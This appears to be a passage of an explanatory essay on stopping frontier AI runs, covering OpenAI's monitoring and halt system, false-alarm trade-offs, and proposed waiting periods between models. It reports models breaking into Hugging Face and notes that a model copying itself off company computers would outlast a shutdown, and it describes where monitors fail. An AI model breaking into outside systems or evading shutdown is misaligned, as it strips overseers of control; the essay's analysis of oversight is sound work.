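This shows that a cluster of bad outcomes at weekends can have a cause other than staffing, and the same caution applies to OpenAI's dates. Staffing still matters, though. A hospital with few specialists on a Sunday still has nurses and other doctors, and nobody would expect good results with no staff at all.

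The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 happened on a Thursday afternoon, while American stock traders were at work. Share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, American regulators traced the fall partly to a large automated sale that began at 2:32 p.m. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard in Chicago stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

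The five-second halt was too short for anyone to understand the crash, and regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation. The halt still helped because the exchange had decided in advance what would trigger it. But trading continued outside Chicago, and for about another 15 minutes some shares sold for as little as a cent. Regulators later introduced automatic limits for individual shares.

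An exchange can easily measure prices, but an AI company has no single number for judging when its AI has become dangerous. Stopping by mistake need not be very expensive, though, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can usually resume from a recent one after a false alarm.

### Who can stop a run at three in the morning

Automatic monitors can run at all hours, and companies can pay staff to be on call. OpenAI has relied on both more heavily since July. Its monitors check the reasoning and actions of its models, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November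 the monitoring covered all internal use of models with access to tools.

In November OpenAI also announced a system for carrying out the decision. *Control Room* describes software that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and can halt their output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) connects the system with an earlier alert that had not led to the expected shutdown.

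If everything works as planned, the company needs about an hour to go from the first sign of trouble to a stop:

30 minutes to notify + 30 minutes to judge + 35 seconds to halt ≈ 1 hour

At that speed, it makes fairly little difference whether it is a Tuesday afternoon or a Saturday night. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, already knowing what sort of behaviour to look for.

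The rule about uncertain alarms may matter even more than the speed. On 27 June, the on-call staff decided that they didn't need to stop the test. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it unless they could show that the alarm was false. The rule also gives some protection to a junior employee alone at three in the morning, because the company has asked for pauses in such cases. Without it, an employee might hesitate to interrupt an expensive run on a guess. The managers on duty in Branwen's story had no such authority.

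Companies don't always give the power to stop a model to someone independent. In OpenAI's system for its long-running models, the monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can then let the model continue. The user generally wants the model to finish, so they may dismiss the warning too easily. But if the user is asleep, the model stays paused, which is the right default at night because nobody has to be awake for the pause to work.

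Frequent false alarms could undermine all of this. If a company runs a million sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000, staff will receive ten false alarms a day and may start to dismiss alarms by habit. A less sensitive monitor will miss more real problems. Better monitoring also uses a lot of computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new checks take roughly a fifth as much compute as the model use they monitor. A company that is short of computing power, or afraid of falling behind, would be tempted to monitor less.

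An hour is also too long if a model can do serious harm in ten minutes. A company then needs automatic stops like those on an exchange, with people deciding afterwards whether to restart. OpenAI has moved some way towards this. In August it was working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it paged didn't respond, and Control Room halts the models if Control Room itself fails. These measures make it less important whether anyone is in the building, but they still depend on the monitor detecting the danger, which is hard if a model does something nobody thought to look for.

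### Proposals to gain time

Better alarms can shorten the response to a single event, but they can't make a parliament pass a law faster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. If people can't decide much faster, the alternative is to slow AI down. Amodei (2026) argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, to give work on preventing risks time to keep up.

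*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would limit the speed of self-improvement by requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days between models. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for itself. The company has also delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

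The effect of a waiting period depends heavily on its length. Suppose each doubling of efficiency in the ten-month example requires a new model, and the waiting period must pass between one model and the next.

| Waiting period | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 10 months |
| 14 days | 11 months |
| 60 days | 21 months |
| 90 days | 30 months |

A 14-day wait adds only about a month, because it affects only the last four doublings. But it prevents the sudden ending, since the final doubling takes two weeks instead of four days. A 60- or 90-day wait slows almost the whole process. The real effect would probably be smaller, because older models and human researchers could keep working during the wait, and a company could put more improvements into each new model.

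METR recently spent eleven weeks on its assessment of Anthropic, and OpenAI needed about eight weeks to get from the first signs in May to understanding what its models had done. A 60-day wait would have been just long enough for OpenAI but too short for METR, and 90 days would have been enough for both. Fourteen days would have been far too short for either, though it is long enough for a quick review of a new model.

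OpenAI has also slowed down, though it has not adopted a fixed waiting period. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved its security and monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run remained on hold. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of every leading reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Such a requirement would make it harder for a company to resume testing two days after a serious alert, as OpenAI did in July.

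One objection to limiting the speed of AI progress is that nobody knows how to measure it well enough. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes a supporter of pacing who admits to having no idea how to do it. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, so a company accused of breaking a limit of twice the old pace could easily dispute the figure. A waiting period avoids this problem because days are easy to count. But a fixed number of days allows much more progress if each new model is a bigger advance than the last.

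Other critics don't trust the people who propose the limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. Any rule that slows everyone down could help the leader keep its lead. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that an earlier Anthropic proposal for a coordinated slowdown didn't seem genuine and that Amodei probably wanted to keep going at full speed. Anthropic's delayed training run is some evidence against that. But the company's self-imposed wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei wants the law to require, which supports Karpf's case for having someone else set the rules.

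The hardest problem is getting competitors to slow down too. If a company is three months ahead and waits 90 days, a rival that doesn't wait could use that time to catch up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls Anthropic's idea an extremely complex form of arms control, because several laboratories in several countries would have to agree. The same article predicts that self-improvement will shorten the development of new AI from months to "literally seconds", far faster than Davidson or Ord expects. If that were right, a company that ignored even a short wait would gain an enormous advantage.

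Amodei opposes a complete pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to braking a car and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to it, or at least not one the driver can't switch off. Pacing isn't enough for someone who thinks AI development is already going too fast.

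A company can prepare to shut its systems down without waiting for its rivals to agree. Chan and colleagues recommend building the option to stop high-stakes AI research experiments, along with emergency plans for losing control of highly capable systems. They also recommend a limit on how fast capabilities grow, and international agreements so that countries can slow down without fear of falling behind. A shutdown option puts little burden on a company until it is used, and it works at night if the company has decided beforehand who may use it and when. But it works only on computers the company controls, so if a model had already copied itself elsewhere, the copy would keep running.
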